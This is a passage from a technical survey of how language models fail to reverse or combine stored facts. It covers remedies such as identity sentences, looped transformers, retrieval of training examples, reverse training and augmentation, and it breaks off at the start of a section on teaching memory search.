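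Even the best Thought Gestalt model therefore still preferred the wrong answer. The test also gave the statement in the prompt, where larger models can already reverse it. Mistral 7B, which Borazjanizadeh and McClelland included for comparison, had no trouble with the test. Sentence vectors may help small models learn to reverse statements in the prompt with less data, but the experiment doesn't show whether they help a model reverse a fact stored in its weights.

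## Linking an entity's two roles inside an ordinary transformer

Wang and Sun rebuilt the model so that it represents a person the same way whether they are the source or the target. Other researchers think an ordinary left-to-right transformer can learn to link the two roles on its own, if training favours the right solution among the many that fit the data. To encourage this, one group adds sentences that contain no new facts, and another uses stronger weight decay.

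### The Identity Bridge

Xutao Ma, Yixiao Huang, Hanlin Zhu and Somayeh Sojoudi, who wrote *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, propose training the model on added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", along with "Alice's husband is Bob". They took the idea from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), which uses it for two-hop questions.

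The identity sentences don't state who is married to whom. They do make "Alice" a prediction target, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary for reversal. But the gradient argument for a single storage matrix implies that the model must also be trained to predict "Alice" with "Bob" in its input, and the identity sentences don't provide that training.

Ma and colleagues prove that the sentences can work anyway in a one-layer transformer. In their model, attention gives equal weight to the entity and the relation, so the scores of the possible answers come from adding two columns of a matrix $W$, one for the entity and one for the relation. They set the vector for "wife" to the negative of the vector for "husband", and the vector for "name" to zero. They justify this by noting that pretrained models often represent opposite relations as opposite directions. The proof therefore assumes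 that the model already represents "wife" as the inverse of "husband".

The proof relies on the implicit bias of gradient descent. Once the model ranks the right answer first for every training sentence, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights. Many weight matrices produce this ranking. Among those that give every right answer a lead of at least 1, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights, up to scale.

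What counts as smallest depends on whether $W$ is one matrix or the product of an output matrix $W_O$ and a value matrix $W_V$. Take single numbers first. The cheapest way to make $w$ as a product $uv$ is to give both factors the size $\sqrt{|w|}$, which makes $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ equal to $|w|$. A single merged number costs $\tfrac12 w^2$. For matrices, as Huang and colleagues explain, separate factors lead to the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values:

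$$\lVert W\rVert_* = \min_{W_O W_V^\top = W}\ \tfrac12\left(\lVert W_O\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V\rVert_F^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, which is also what training minimises when $W$ is a single merged matrix.

### A case with two couples

Suppose Alice is married to Bob, and Carol to Dan. The training data name each wife's husband and include an identity sentence for all four people. The part of $W$ that tells the couples apart then comes down to four numbers. Each is the amount by which an input supports the right couple's member over the other couple's:

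| Output | Input is a wife | Input is a husband |
|---|---|---|
| A wife | 1 (identity sentence) | $g$ (reverse query) |
| A husband | 1 (marriage fact) | 1 (identity sentence) |

The training sentences require three of these numbers to be at least 1 but don't constrain $g$. With those three equal to 1 and $g$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of the matrix is $\sqrt{4+(1-g)^2}$. Filling in the reverse fact by raising $g$ from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the norm from 2.24 to 2. At $g=1$ the two rows are identical, so a single pattern accounts for all four entries.

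Reversal needs both the added identity sentences and the separate matrices. Without the identity sentences, the two diagonal entries can be zero, and the norm is then $1+|g|$, which is lowest at $g=0$. With the identity sentences but a merged matrix, the sum of squares is $3+g^2$, which is also lowest at $g=0$.

The rest of $W$, which handles what the two couples have in common, pulls $g$ back down. Solving the full problem gives $g \approx 0.44$ and these scores for "Bob's wife is", scaled so that the right answer leads by at least 1 on every training sentence:

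| Training data | Matrices | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriages only | Separate | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| With identity sentences | Merged | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| With identity sentences | Separate | 0.86 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −1.14 |

In the first two rows, the model gives the wives the highest scores but doesn't score Bob's wife above the others. In the last row, Alice has the highest score, and further training scales up all the scores, so her probability tends to 1.

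Ma and colleagues prove that the right answer scores highest whenever there are two or more couples, assuming the norm problem has only one best solution. Gradient descent might still stop at a worse solution, since it is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point. In a simulation with ten couples, however, the trained weights matched the predicted ones and the model passed every reversal test.

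### A pretrained model

The method was less reliable in Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained model from Meta. Ma and colleagues randomly paired real first names into 100 couples and fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about them. The model never learned to reverse the marriages with the plain identity sentences. It output "Bob" about 60% of the time when asked for Bob's wife, apparently because it had learned to copy the name in the question.

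They then reworded the training data:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (repeated six times)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

With this version, the model answered nearly 50% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?" correctly, compared with about 0% after training on the marriages alone. A test with parents and children gave similar results. The abstract of the published conference version gives 40% instead of 50%.

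Accuracy fell sharply as names got longer, from close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, rising from 12% at 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, then falling to 33% at 0.45. The main experiments used the setting with the best test score, so the headline result is somewhat inflated.

The rewording turns reversal into the kind of inference that Huang and colleagues studied with cities and languages. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and the training data also give the wife of "Alice's husband". The model has to infer that "Bob" has the same wife. Ma and colleagues prove that, with suitable vectors for the relations, the two problems are equivalent in their one-layer model.

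*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) analyses this kind of transfer in another simplified transformer. Training on a shared property gives two entities similar internal representations, so a further property learned for one also applies to the other. But this fails if the model learns the further property before the link between the entities. For the couples, that would mean a model couldn't learn all the identity sentences first and the marriages later. The proof also requires the shared property to appear more often than the further one, although the experiments worked with equal numbers. That requirement fits the finding that repeating the marriage facts helped Llama.

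### A change to the data that reveals a bias

The Identity Bridge changes the training data but not the architecture or loss. It is of little practical use, because the version that works requires someone to mark the names and to know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and anyone who knows this could add "Bob's wife is Alice" directly. The sentences it adds are also always true only for one-to-one relations. For example, "The child of Alice's parent is Alice" may be false if Alice has a brother.

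The experiment is still relevant to inductive bias because none of the added sentences says that Alice is Bob's wife. A model can fit all the training data without being able to name Bob's wife, as the merged matrix does in the two-couple case. A correct answer to the reverse query therefore comes from a preference for solutions built from shared patterns. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes learn a reverse fact through next-token training without ever being trained to predict the source from the target.

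The same preference can produce false inferences. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language, and the models extended the pairings to new people, for example by inferring which language a person codes in from the country they live in. Gemma 2 9B ranked the implied language 0.19 on average, where 0 is the top answer. A stronger bias towards shared patterns could therefore increase hallucinations as well as improve reversal.

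### Relations as matrices

Kim and colleagues' experiments with invented families show that left-to-right transformers can learn a more general link without identity sentences. In the models that could name the parents missing from the training data, the matrix $M_r$ for each relation works in both directions because

$$s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s$$

The transpose therefore handles the inverse relation. A model that multiplies one person's vector by a matrix to get another person's vector would need the inverse matrix, which usually differs from the transpose.

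Kim and colleagues confirmed that the transposed matrices work, but this adds little evidence. They fitted each matrix to a list of true pairs, and the list for "wife" is the list for "husband" with the two people swapped, so with the same fitting settings, the best matrix for one relation is the transpose of the best matrix for the other. Their test of combined relations is more informative. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" produced a matrix that picked out fathers, which the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee.

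This matrix structure appeared only at weight-decay settings of 1.0 or more, and the outcome still depended on the random seed at settings up to 6.0. A typical failed model scored below 40%, close to the one in three expected from picking any father or mother in the right family. In successful models, the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9 of 12.

The nuclear norm offers a plausible explanation. Weight decay penalises the squared entries of each matrix, so when two matrices are multiplied, it acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed that this reduces the rank of such products in attention layers. A matrix's rank is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a weight decay of 0.1, the default, leaves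 these products close to full rank, while 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the query-key product.

That is surprisingly close to the threshold in the family experiments, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, since the effect of a setting also depends on the learning rate and length of training. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure rank. Increasing weight decay could harm a large language model, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that forcing these products to low rank can damage language modelling.

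### What happens to edits

Kim and colleagues tested how edits spread by changing one woman's husband at a time, 50 times per model, by fine-tuning part of a single layer. In the models with the matrix structure, edits spread to related facts and were less likely to damage unrelated ones. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure is clearest, perhaps because later layers then build the rest of the representation from the edited fact.

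Across models, the clarity of the matrix structure accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread. But the models fall into two groups, one that can reverse facts and one that can't, and almost anything that differs between the groups would correlate strongly with how well edits spread. A stronger test would be to disrupt the structure in a model that can reverse facts and check whether edits stop spreading.

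The tests also counted an edit as successful only if the new husband became the father of the woman's children. This holds in the invented families, where a mother's husband is always the father, but not when a real woman remarries. A model that automatically spreads edits to related facts needs to have learned which facts depend on each other.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

These results don't contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorem that a one-layer transformer does no better than chance on a direction it wasn't trained on. Hanlin Zhu, its first author, is also an author of the Identity Bridge paper. The theorem depends on assumptions that the newer work drops:

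| Assumption in the theorem | Identity Bridge | Invented families |
|---|---|---|
| One merged storage matrix | Separate value and output matrices | Separate matrices in 12 layers |
| The relation doesn't affect the prediction | The relation's vector adds to the scores | Attention can use the relation |
| No sentence maps an entity to itself | Identity sentences | Kept |
| No weight decay | Kept in the proof, dropped for Llama | Strong weight decay |
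| Each tested pair appears in one order only | Kept | Names appear in many orders |

The Identity Bridge could not work in the theorem's original model. That model ignores the relation, so it would have to predict both "Bob" and "Alice" from "Alice" alone and could not fit the training data.

The last row is a reason to be cautious about the invented families. Kim and colleagues put all the facts about a family into one document, in random order, so a child's name often comes before a parent's. This order gives little hint of who is whose parent, but it trains the model to produce parents' names when their children's names are already in the context. That training can't be enough by itself, since models with weak weight decay were trained on the same documents and failed.

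The simpler model that Zhu and colleagues analysed scores pairs with $x^\top \Theta y$, which has the same form as the formula for the family relations. But its token vectors are fixed and nearly perpendicular, so training on one couple has almost no effect on the scores for another. A transformer learns its internal vectors, and can arrange those for thousands of people so that one matrix per relation fits them all.

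## Architectures that combine or retrieve stored facts

Most remedies for the reversal curse change how a model learns a single fact, so they don't fix other failures of latent generalisation. For example, a model may know that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol, yet be unable to name the wife of Alice's son. An agent may pass an object in a maze many times and still fail to return to it when asked.

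Researchers have tried two architectural changes on such tasks. One runs the same layers several times so that the model can look up one fact and use the result to look up another. The other adds an episodic memory, a store of past training examples that the model can retrieve into its context.

### Why the second lookup fails

If a model has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups in one pass through its layers. Early layers must find Bob, called the bridge entity, so that later layers can start from Bob and find Carol.

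The storage matrix from the one-layer theory can be extended to show what goes wrong. Let $Y_1$ hold the facts that the early layers can look up, and $Y_2$ those that the later layers can look up. Leaving out the relation words, the support that Alice (A) gives to Carol (C) through Bob (B) is

$$(Y_2 Y_1)[C,A] = Y_2[C,B]\; Y_1[B,A]$$

A question about one fact needs only one lookup, so training on "Bob's wife is Carol" can lower the loss by storing the fact only in the early layers. $Y_2[C,B]$ then stays at zero, and so does the product, even though the model answers every single-fact question perfectly.

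Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found this arrangement in trained networks in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with 273,600 two-hop statements. The two-hop statements combined only 95% of the facts, and the model saw the other 5% only as single facts.

After about 14,000 training steps the model had fitted its training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%, even for facts from the 95%. With roughly fifty times as much training, it correctly answered almost all the new questions about those facts. Generalisation that comes long after a model has memorised its training set is called grokking. On questions that combined facts from the other 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

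Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed by translating the network's internal states into token predictions and swapping states between runs to find which ones affected the answer. After grokking, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity, and the upper layers did the second lookup using their own copies of the facts. The upper layers had no copies of facts that had never served as a second step in training.

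The researchers attribute grokking to a difference in how much the network has to store. A network that memorises everything stores about 312,000 statements, made up of the 38,000 facts that appear in combinations and the 273,600 combinations. A network that keeps two copies of those facts stores at most 76,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make grokking faster. But copying a fact that is never needed in the second step doesn't reduce storage, so longer training doesn't help with the other 5% of facts, which don't appear in combinations.

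The model did better in another experiment, where it had to compare two entities, for example by saying which of two people was younger. After grokking, it could also compare entities whose facts had never appeared in any training comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the same layers can do both in parallel. Two-hop questions are harder because the second lookup needs the result of the first.

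Wang and colleagues also tried to fix this directly by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four. This model did learn to combine facts it had only seen separately, though much more slowly than it learned to answer new questions about the other 95% of the facts.

Large pretrained models can answer some two-hop questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, couldn't combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on real facts with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. One likely reason that well-known facts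 are easier to combine than rare or newly learned ones is that pretraining text uses them in many ways, including as second steps, which trains the network to store them at several depths.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies one block of layers $f_\theta$ several times, feeding the output of each loop into the next:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta\big(h^{(r)}\big)$$

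In the simplified picture, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ become a single matrix $Y$. The support for Carol is then $Y[C,B]\,Y[B,A]$, and the model needs to store each fact only once.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on a dataset of the same size and design as the one in the grokking study. They ran a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one loop, the model never learned to combine facts it had only seen separately. With two loops it began to succeed, converging after about 7,000 epochs, and with four loops it converged after about 2,000. Training with four loops also took fewer hours, even though each step took more computation.

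An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers run twice, but it stayed at zero on these questions however long it trained, so extra depth alone is not enough. The bridge entity became readable only around the seventh layer, which left almost no layers for a second lookup.

Kohli and colleagues then tested much longer chains, using 200 entities and ten relations. Training started with two-hop questions and added a hop each time the model reached 95% accuracy. A model with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. When it ran more loops at answer time than in training, it could follow chains of up to 24 hops. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops at answer time.

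As the number of loops increases, the model's preference for the right answer rises to a peak and then falls, which the researchers call overthinking. Varying the number of loops at random during training slowed the decline.

Their first version of the long-chain test also shows that multi-hop scores can be misleading. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80, but they mostly ignored the start of the chain because the last few relations nearly determined the answer. The researchers fixed this by making every relation one-to-one, so that each starting entity leads to a different answer.

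### A mismatch between loops

Looping did much worse in a stricter test. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built two separate sets of 500 entities that shared the same 50 relations. Training included 5,000 single facts about each set, but two-hop questions about the first set only. No entity in the second set had therefore been a bridge in a training question, whereas nearly every entity had been one in the study by Kohli and colleagues, which kept only 5% of the facts out of combinations.

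| Model | New questions, first set (%) | Questions, second set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with twice the layers | Below 20 | About 0 |
| Two loops | 71.1 | 8.3 |
| Two loops, with the state between them corrected | Near 100 | Near 100 |
| DiscoLoop | Near 100 | Near 100 |

The 8.3% resulted from the form in which the looped model's first loop passed on its result. The model could recall every individual fact in one loop, and after the first loop it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1, even for the second set. But the internal state that predicted "Bob" was not much like the embedding of "Bob" that the layers normally receive as input. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.27 for the second set.

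Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining. Between the loops, they replaced about half of the state at the bridge position with the embedding of the most probable token. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on both sets. This result is strong evidence that the mismatch caused most of the failures.

DiscoLoop makes a similar correction part of the network. After each loop except the last, it adds a weighted average of token embeddings to the state $h$:

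$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v(h)\, W[v]\Big)$$

Here $p_v(h)$ is the probability the state gives to token $v$, $W[v]$ is that token's embedding, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the first loop gives Bob a probability of 0.9 and Dan 0.1, the average is 0.9 times Bob's embedding plus 0.1 times Dan's, rescaled. The model also keeps the original state, so it doesn't lose the other information in it.

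On three-hop questions about the second set, DiscoLoop scored roughly 65%, while plain looping stayed near zero. DiscoLoop also worked when the facts were English sentences. The gains in ordinary language modelling were small. Models with 440 million weights trained on 20 billion tokens averaged 50.5 on seven benchmarks with DiscoLoop and 49.3 with plain looping, with only one training run of each.

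Wang and Sun blame the reversal curse on a similar inconsistency between reading and predicting an entity, so the same correction might help with reversal, but Fu and colleagues didn't test that. Their "reverse" format only changes the word order of a two-hop question, from "Finley's teacher's wife" to "the wife of the teacher of Finley".

It is also unclear how well looped models handle facts learned later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a transformer with shared weights learned a two-step procedure that transferred to new facts less well than expected.

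### Storing facts and using them

A looped model might do better because it stores more facts in the same number of weights, or because it makes better use of the facts it has. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured these two effects separately in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. (This is not the Zhu group that proved the theorem on one-way storage.) The paper introduced Ouro, a pair of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained with four loops on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. The measurements come from much smaller models trained on artificial data.

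The storage test used biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, each with a name and five random attributes, such as a university and an employer. Because the attributes are random, the amount of information in the data is known exactly; for example, specifying one of 256 employers takes 8 bits. A model's loss on the attributes shows how many bits it has learned. Models with between 1 million and 40 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight, whether they ran their layers once or four times.

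This agrees with *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which introduced the measure and found that ordinary models store about 2 bits per weight when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain by the paper's estimate.

Looping made a large difference to how well models used what they had stored. In one test, the model had to work out a nested sum or product modulo 23 without writing any intermediate steps. For example, $(5 \times 6) + 10$ is 40, which leaves 17 after subtracting 23. The rules of arithmetic modulo 23 are the stored facts, and a longer expression needs more of them in sequence. Accuracy was, in per cent:

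| Network | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

Every looped network did better than the same layers run once. The 12-layer network is a fairer comparison because it does as much computation as the looped ones. The network that runs three layers four times easily beat it on the longest expressions, but the one that runs six layers twice did no better than it on those and did worse on medium-length ones.

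The arithmetic test also suits looped models because it needs few stored facts. At 2 bits per weight, three looped layers can hold only about a quarter as many facts as twelve separate layers that use the same compute. This is a serious disadvantage for a general language model, which has to store many facts.

Zhu and colleagues also tested three-hop questions about invented people. Models with more loops learned to answer them from fewer examples. But the test questions, though new, came from the same pool as the training questions, so this is weaker evidence than success on facts never combined in training would be.

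### Loops, strict reversal and computation

None of these looping studies tests strict reversal, and there is a simple reason to expect little improvement. Running the layers $n$ times is like multiplying $Y$ by itself $n$ times. If training stored only the link from A to B, and no chain of other facts leads from B back to A, then

$$Y^n[A,B] = 0 \ \text{ for every } n$$

Repeating a lookup can't supply a link that was never stored, even in a real network, which is more complex than a simple matrix product. Looping should help more with non-strict reversals, as written-out reasoning did in Chaudhry and colleagues' tests.

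Looping also adds computation at answer time, although it produces no extra text. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-weight Ouro model does roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with more than 5 billion weights, and it matches ordinary models of about 4 billion weights on most benchmarks. Looping therefore saves memory for weights but not computation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this view of a looped model as a deep network with repeated weights. In Ouro and Huginn, another pretrained looped model, a layer's effect on the final output depended on when it ran rather than on which weights it used.

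Ouro eventually stops improving as it runs more loops, whereas a model that reasons in writing can keep improving by reasoning for longer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scored 41.2% with one loop, 67.5% with four and 64.5% with eight. A trained exit rule can save some computation by stopping early on easy tokens. With this rule, the model scored about 66% using an average of 2.5 loops.

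Loops can also use more memory while the model runs, because each loop normally keeps its own record of the earlier tokens for attention. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs the records from all four loops while reading the prompt, but only the last loop's while writing the answer. Keeping only that record while writing lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 78.92% to 78.85%.

### Bringing training examples back into context

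The memory layers that Wang and Sun use are trained weights inside the network, whereas an episodic memory keeps the original training examples. If a model can reverse or combine facts in its context but not facts stored in its weights, a retrieval system can find the relevant examples in the episodic memory and put them in the context.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea in *Latent learning* on four kinds of task:

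| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols | Encode symbols that appeared in a codebook's definition but never in a worked encoding |
| Reversals | 39,800 of 40,000 statements about 1,000 entities | The 200 missing reversals |
| Semantic structure | 11,000 documents about a hierarchy of 1,100 entities | Reversals, syllogisms, and facts that follow from a category's parent |
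| Navigation | Routes to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze | Find one of the other five objects |

The navigation task is closest to the original experiments with rats. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and it often passes the five test objects on the way to something else. In one version, it learned by trial and error from images of 3,072 mazes. In the other, it learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters.

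The researchers used an oracle retriever, which always finds something relevant because it has access to information that a real system would lack. For most tasks, it added at least one relevant training example and some randomly chosen ones to the context. The model received these examples during both training and testing. The loss excluded the retrieved text, so the model was not trained further to predict it.

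With the oracle, the model did very well on the codebook and reversal tests, where the ordinary transformer had scored close to zero. The tested reversals were strictly held out of training, so retrieval does overcome the reversal curse in practice. But it does so by turning each reverse query into a question about a sentence in the context, and the weights still store the fact in only one direction.

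Retrieval helped less on the other tasks. On semantic structure, it helped modestly, and mainly when the data lacked strong associations that gave away the answer. In the mazes, it clearly improved the search for untrained objects, but performance was still far below that for trained objects.

Even the improvement in the text mazes may overstate how flexibly the agent used its memory. There, the oracle returned only routes through the same maze that included the object, and the researchers found that these routes also had to start at or near the agent's position. An agent with such a route in its context could do well by following it until the object came into view.

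Two control experiments rule out simpler explanations for the results on the language-like tasks. Training on much larger batches without retrieval did not help with codebooks or reversals. Retrieving irrelevant examples did not help with reversals either, so the benefit comes from the content of the retrieved text, not from more varied contexts.

### Learning to use the retrieved text

Even perfect retrieval was not enough if the model hadn't learned to use its context. In the reversal data, one training example in eight contained a statement together with its reverse. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these examples, accuracy with the oracle dropped to around 12%. In the codebook data, about half of the training examples gave a codebook's definition and then used it. Without these examples, accuracy on the latent test was around 6%.

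In both cases, the model had relevant text in its context throughout training, so it could have learned to use that text. Perhaps it didn't because it could also lower the loss by memorising each answer. An example that defines a new code and immediately applies it rewards looking back at the definition. The researchers suspect that retrieval helped so little on semantic structure because those documents contain few such clear examples.

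A large pretrained model can usually reverse a statement in its prompt, but a small one may not be able to. Retrieval would not have helped the GPT-2-style models that Borazjanizadeh and McClelland trained, because those models failed to reverse statements even in the prompt.

### From an oracle to a real retriever

Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left open how a system would find the right example. For a strict reversal, this may be fairly easy. "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" contains both names, so an ordinary word search can find it from either one. The order of the names doesn't affect the search, though it strongly affects what a model can recall from its weights.

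Two-hop questions are harder. A search for "the wife of Alice's son" can find "Alice's son is Bob", but "Bob's wife is Carol" mentions neither Alice nor a son. The system has to read the first result and then search for Bob, so retrieval takes several steps, much like written-out reasoning.

Research on memory for AI agents suggests that the gap between real and ideal retrieval can be large. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) describes agents that retrieve records of other agents' earlier attempts at tasks. Adding records of the very same task to the store raised success from 20.07% to 38.69% on household tasks in a text-based simulation, and from 16.58% to 40.38% on website tasks. Both results were well above those with ordinary retrieval. The higher figures are a generous upper limit because the added records solve the exact problem the agent faces, so the gap reflects what was in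 the store as well as how well the agents searched it.

A cleaner test would change only the retriever, keeping the store and the model fixed. *Reproducing LightMem* (2026) uses this design for memories of conversations, comparing 11 retrievers with an oracle. Applying the same design to the four latent-learning tasks would show how much of the oracle's benefit remains with a real retriever.

Finding the right text may still not be enough if the answer depends on many facts. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 5,400 retrieved facts per question, which were sufficient to work out which of two people was older. Guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 33.3% when answering directly and 31.3% when reasoning in writing, and Gemini scored 37.3% and 12.0% respectively. A small transformer that had trained on the facts until it grokked scored 99.3%. Current models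 are far more capable, so the gap is probably much smaller now. The result still shows an advantage of storing facts in weights over retrieving them, since training can combine thousands of facts before anyone asks a question.

Retrieved text also requires more computation at answer time. To make room for it, Lampinen and colleagues increased the length of the model's input from 32 to 128 tokens for reversals, from 256 to 2,048 for codebooks, and from 128 to 1,024 for semantic structure. Most of a transformer's computation grows in proportion to input length, so here it increases by a factor of four to eight. The number of token pairs that attention compares grows with the square of the length, so it increases by a factor of 16 to 64. Because the weights don't change, the system has to retrieve and read the same text again the next time someone asks.

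## The alternatives: more training data and longer reasoning

Two simpler remedies leave the architecture and the loss unchanged. A developer can add training text that states what the original text only implies, so that the weights store that too, or let the model reason in writing before it answers. A new architecture or loss is worth adopting only if it works better than these remedies, or equally well with fewer resources.

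### Reverse training

Reverse training uses each text twice, once as written and once backwards, with the ordinary next-token loss on both. Golovneva and colleagues tried several ways of turning a text round. The main ones would have these effects on "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time":

| Method | Reversed text |
|---|---|
| Word by word | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne |
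| Names kept whole | A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington |
| Random segments | Through Time / of A Journey / the director / Daphne Barrington is |

Using random segments avoids the need for a separate program to find names and keep them whole. Each time a text comes up in training, this method cuts it in new places, into pieces of one to $k$ tokens, and puts a marker between them.

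In a small test, the training data paired 10,000 invented names with 10,000 others. It gave every pair in one order and half of the pairs in the other order as well, and the test asked for the missing half. Accuracy depended on the length of the names, in per cent:

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word by word | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
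| Names kept whole | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary training scored zero even though the model had seen 5,000 reversed pairs from which it could have learned the rule.

Golovneva and colleagues then pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on general text. Reverse training used 1 trillion tokens of text in both directions, so the model processed 2 trillion. They compared it with two ordinary models. The data-matched model read the same 1 trillion tokens once, while the compute-matched model read 2 trillion different tokens. The questions were about real celebrities and their parents, and a model got credit if any of ten attempts was right. The last column is the average over nine standard benchmarks. All scores are in per cent:

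| Training | Naming the parent | Naming the celebrity child | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, data-matched | 2.7 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary, compute-matched | 3.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Reversed, some names kept whole | 3.8 | 10.4 | 47.6 |
| Reversed, random segments | 4.5 | 6.6 | 48.8 |

Reverse training did better than standard training on everything when both used the same text. With the same compute, it was still better at naming the celebrity but did worse on the benchmarks, where new text helped more than reversed old text. Reverse training therefore makes most sense for a developer who is running out of text rather than compute. For the model trained with names kept whole, only 5% of the reversed text preserved them, and the rest was reversed word by word, because finding names in a whole pretraining corpus takes a lot of computation. Even that model scored only 10.4%, though accuracy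 on the reverse questions was still rising when training ended.

Reverse training also works in fine-tuning. Llama-2 7B was fine-tuned on facts about fictitious celebrities, with the name before the description, and then had to give the name from the description. It was right 0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 89.7% after reverse training that kept names whole, and 99.0% after reverse training with random segments. When the description came first in training and the model had to produce it from the name, the scores were 4.0%, 6.0% and 70.0%. Keeping names whole helps little here because the answer is a long phrase, which that method still reverses.

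The method can also fail when a question gives only one detail about a person. In a test on biographies of 100,000 invented people, a model trained on reversed text with names kept whole gave the right full name 99.0% of the time when the question listed all six details, but 0.0% of the time when it gave only the birth date. The name opens each biography, so it comes last in the reversed text, and the model learns to predict it from all the details together. On a smaller set of biographies, a model trained with the any-order loss MLM-U, which hides details at random, reached 68% from the birth date alone.

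### Writing out what the training data imply

Reversing a text can't combine facts from two documents. Lampinen and colleagues proposed a more general form of augmentation, which relies on models reasoning better about text in their context than about facts in their weights. The researchers have a language model read the training data and write down what follows from it, then add these inferences to the fine-tuning set.

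They did this in two ways. In local augmentation, the model gets one sentence at a time and rewords or reverses it. The prompt includes examples, such as turning "Engineering is simpler than science" into "Science is more complex than engineering". In global augmentation, the model gets the entire training set in its context, followed by one document from that set, and writes out every consequence it can find by linking that document to the others.

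With the additions, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the fictitious celebrities rose from near zero to nearly perfect, about as high as with all the training data in the prompt. On reversals of nonsense comparisons and on simple syllogisms, augmented fine-tuning did better than putting the training data in the prompt. It also improved answers to reworded questions about facts stated outright in the training data. The model still had difficulty with questions about categories for which the training data gave only the parent category.

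Augmentation worked better when the researchers split documents into single sentences. They suggest that a model learns little from a statement that the preceding text has already made likely. This is consistent with how the next-token gradient shrinks as the right token becomes more probable. A reworded fact placed directly after the original would therefore teach the model almost nothing.

Global augmentation is difficult to scale up. Doubling the training set doubles both the number of documents and the text the model must read alongside each one, so the model reads four times as much in total. Reusing the computation for the shared text would avoid much of this, but a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens is still far too long for a model's context. A developer would have to choose which documents to put together, and could easily separate two facts that are needed for the same inference.

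### Teaching a model to search its memory

Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this work at answer time instead. Their method has three stages:

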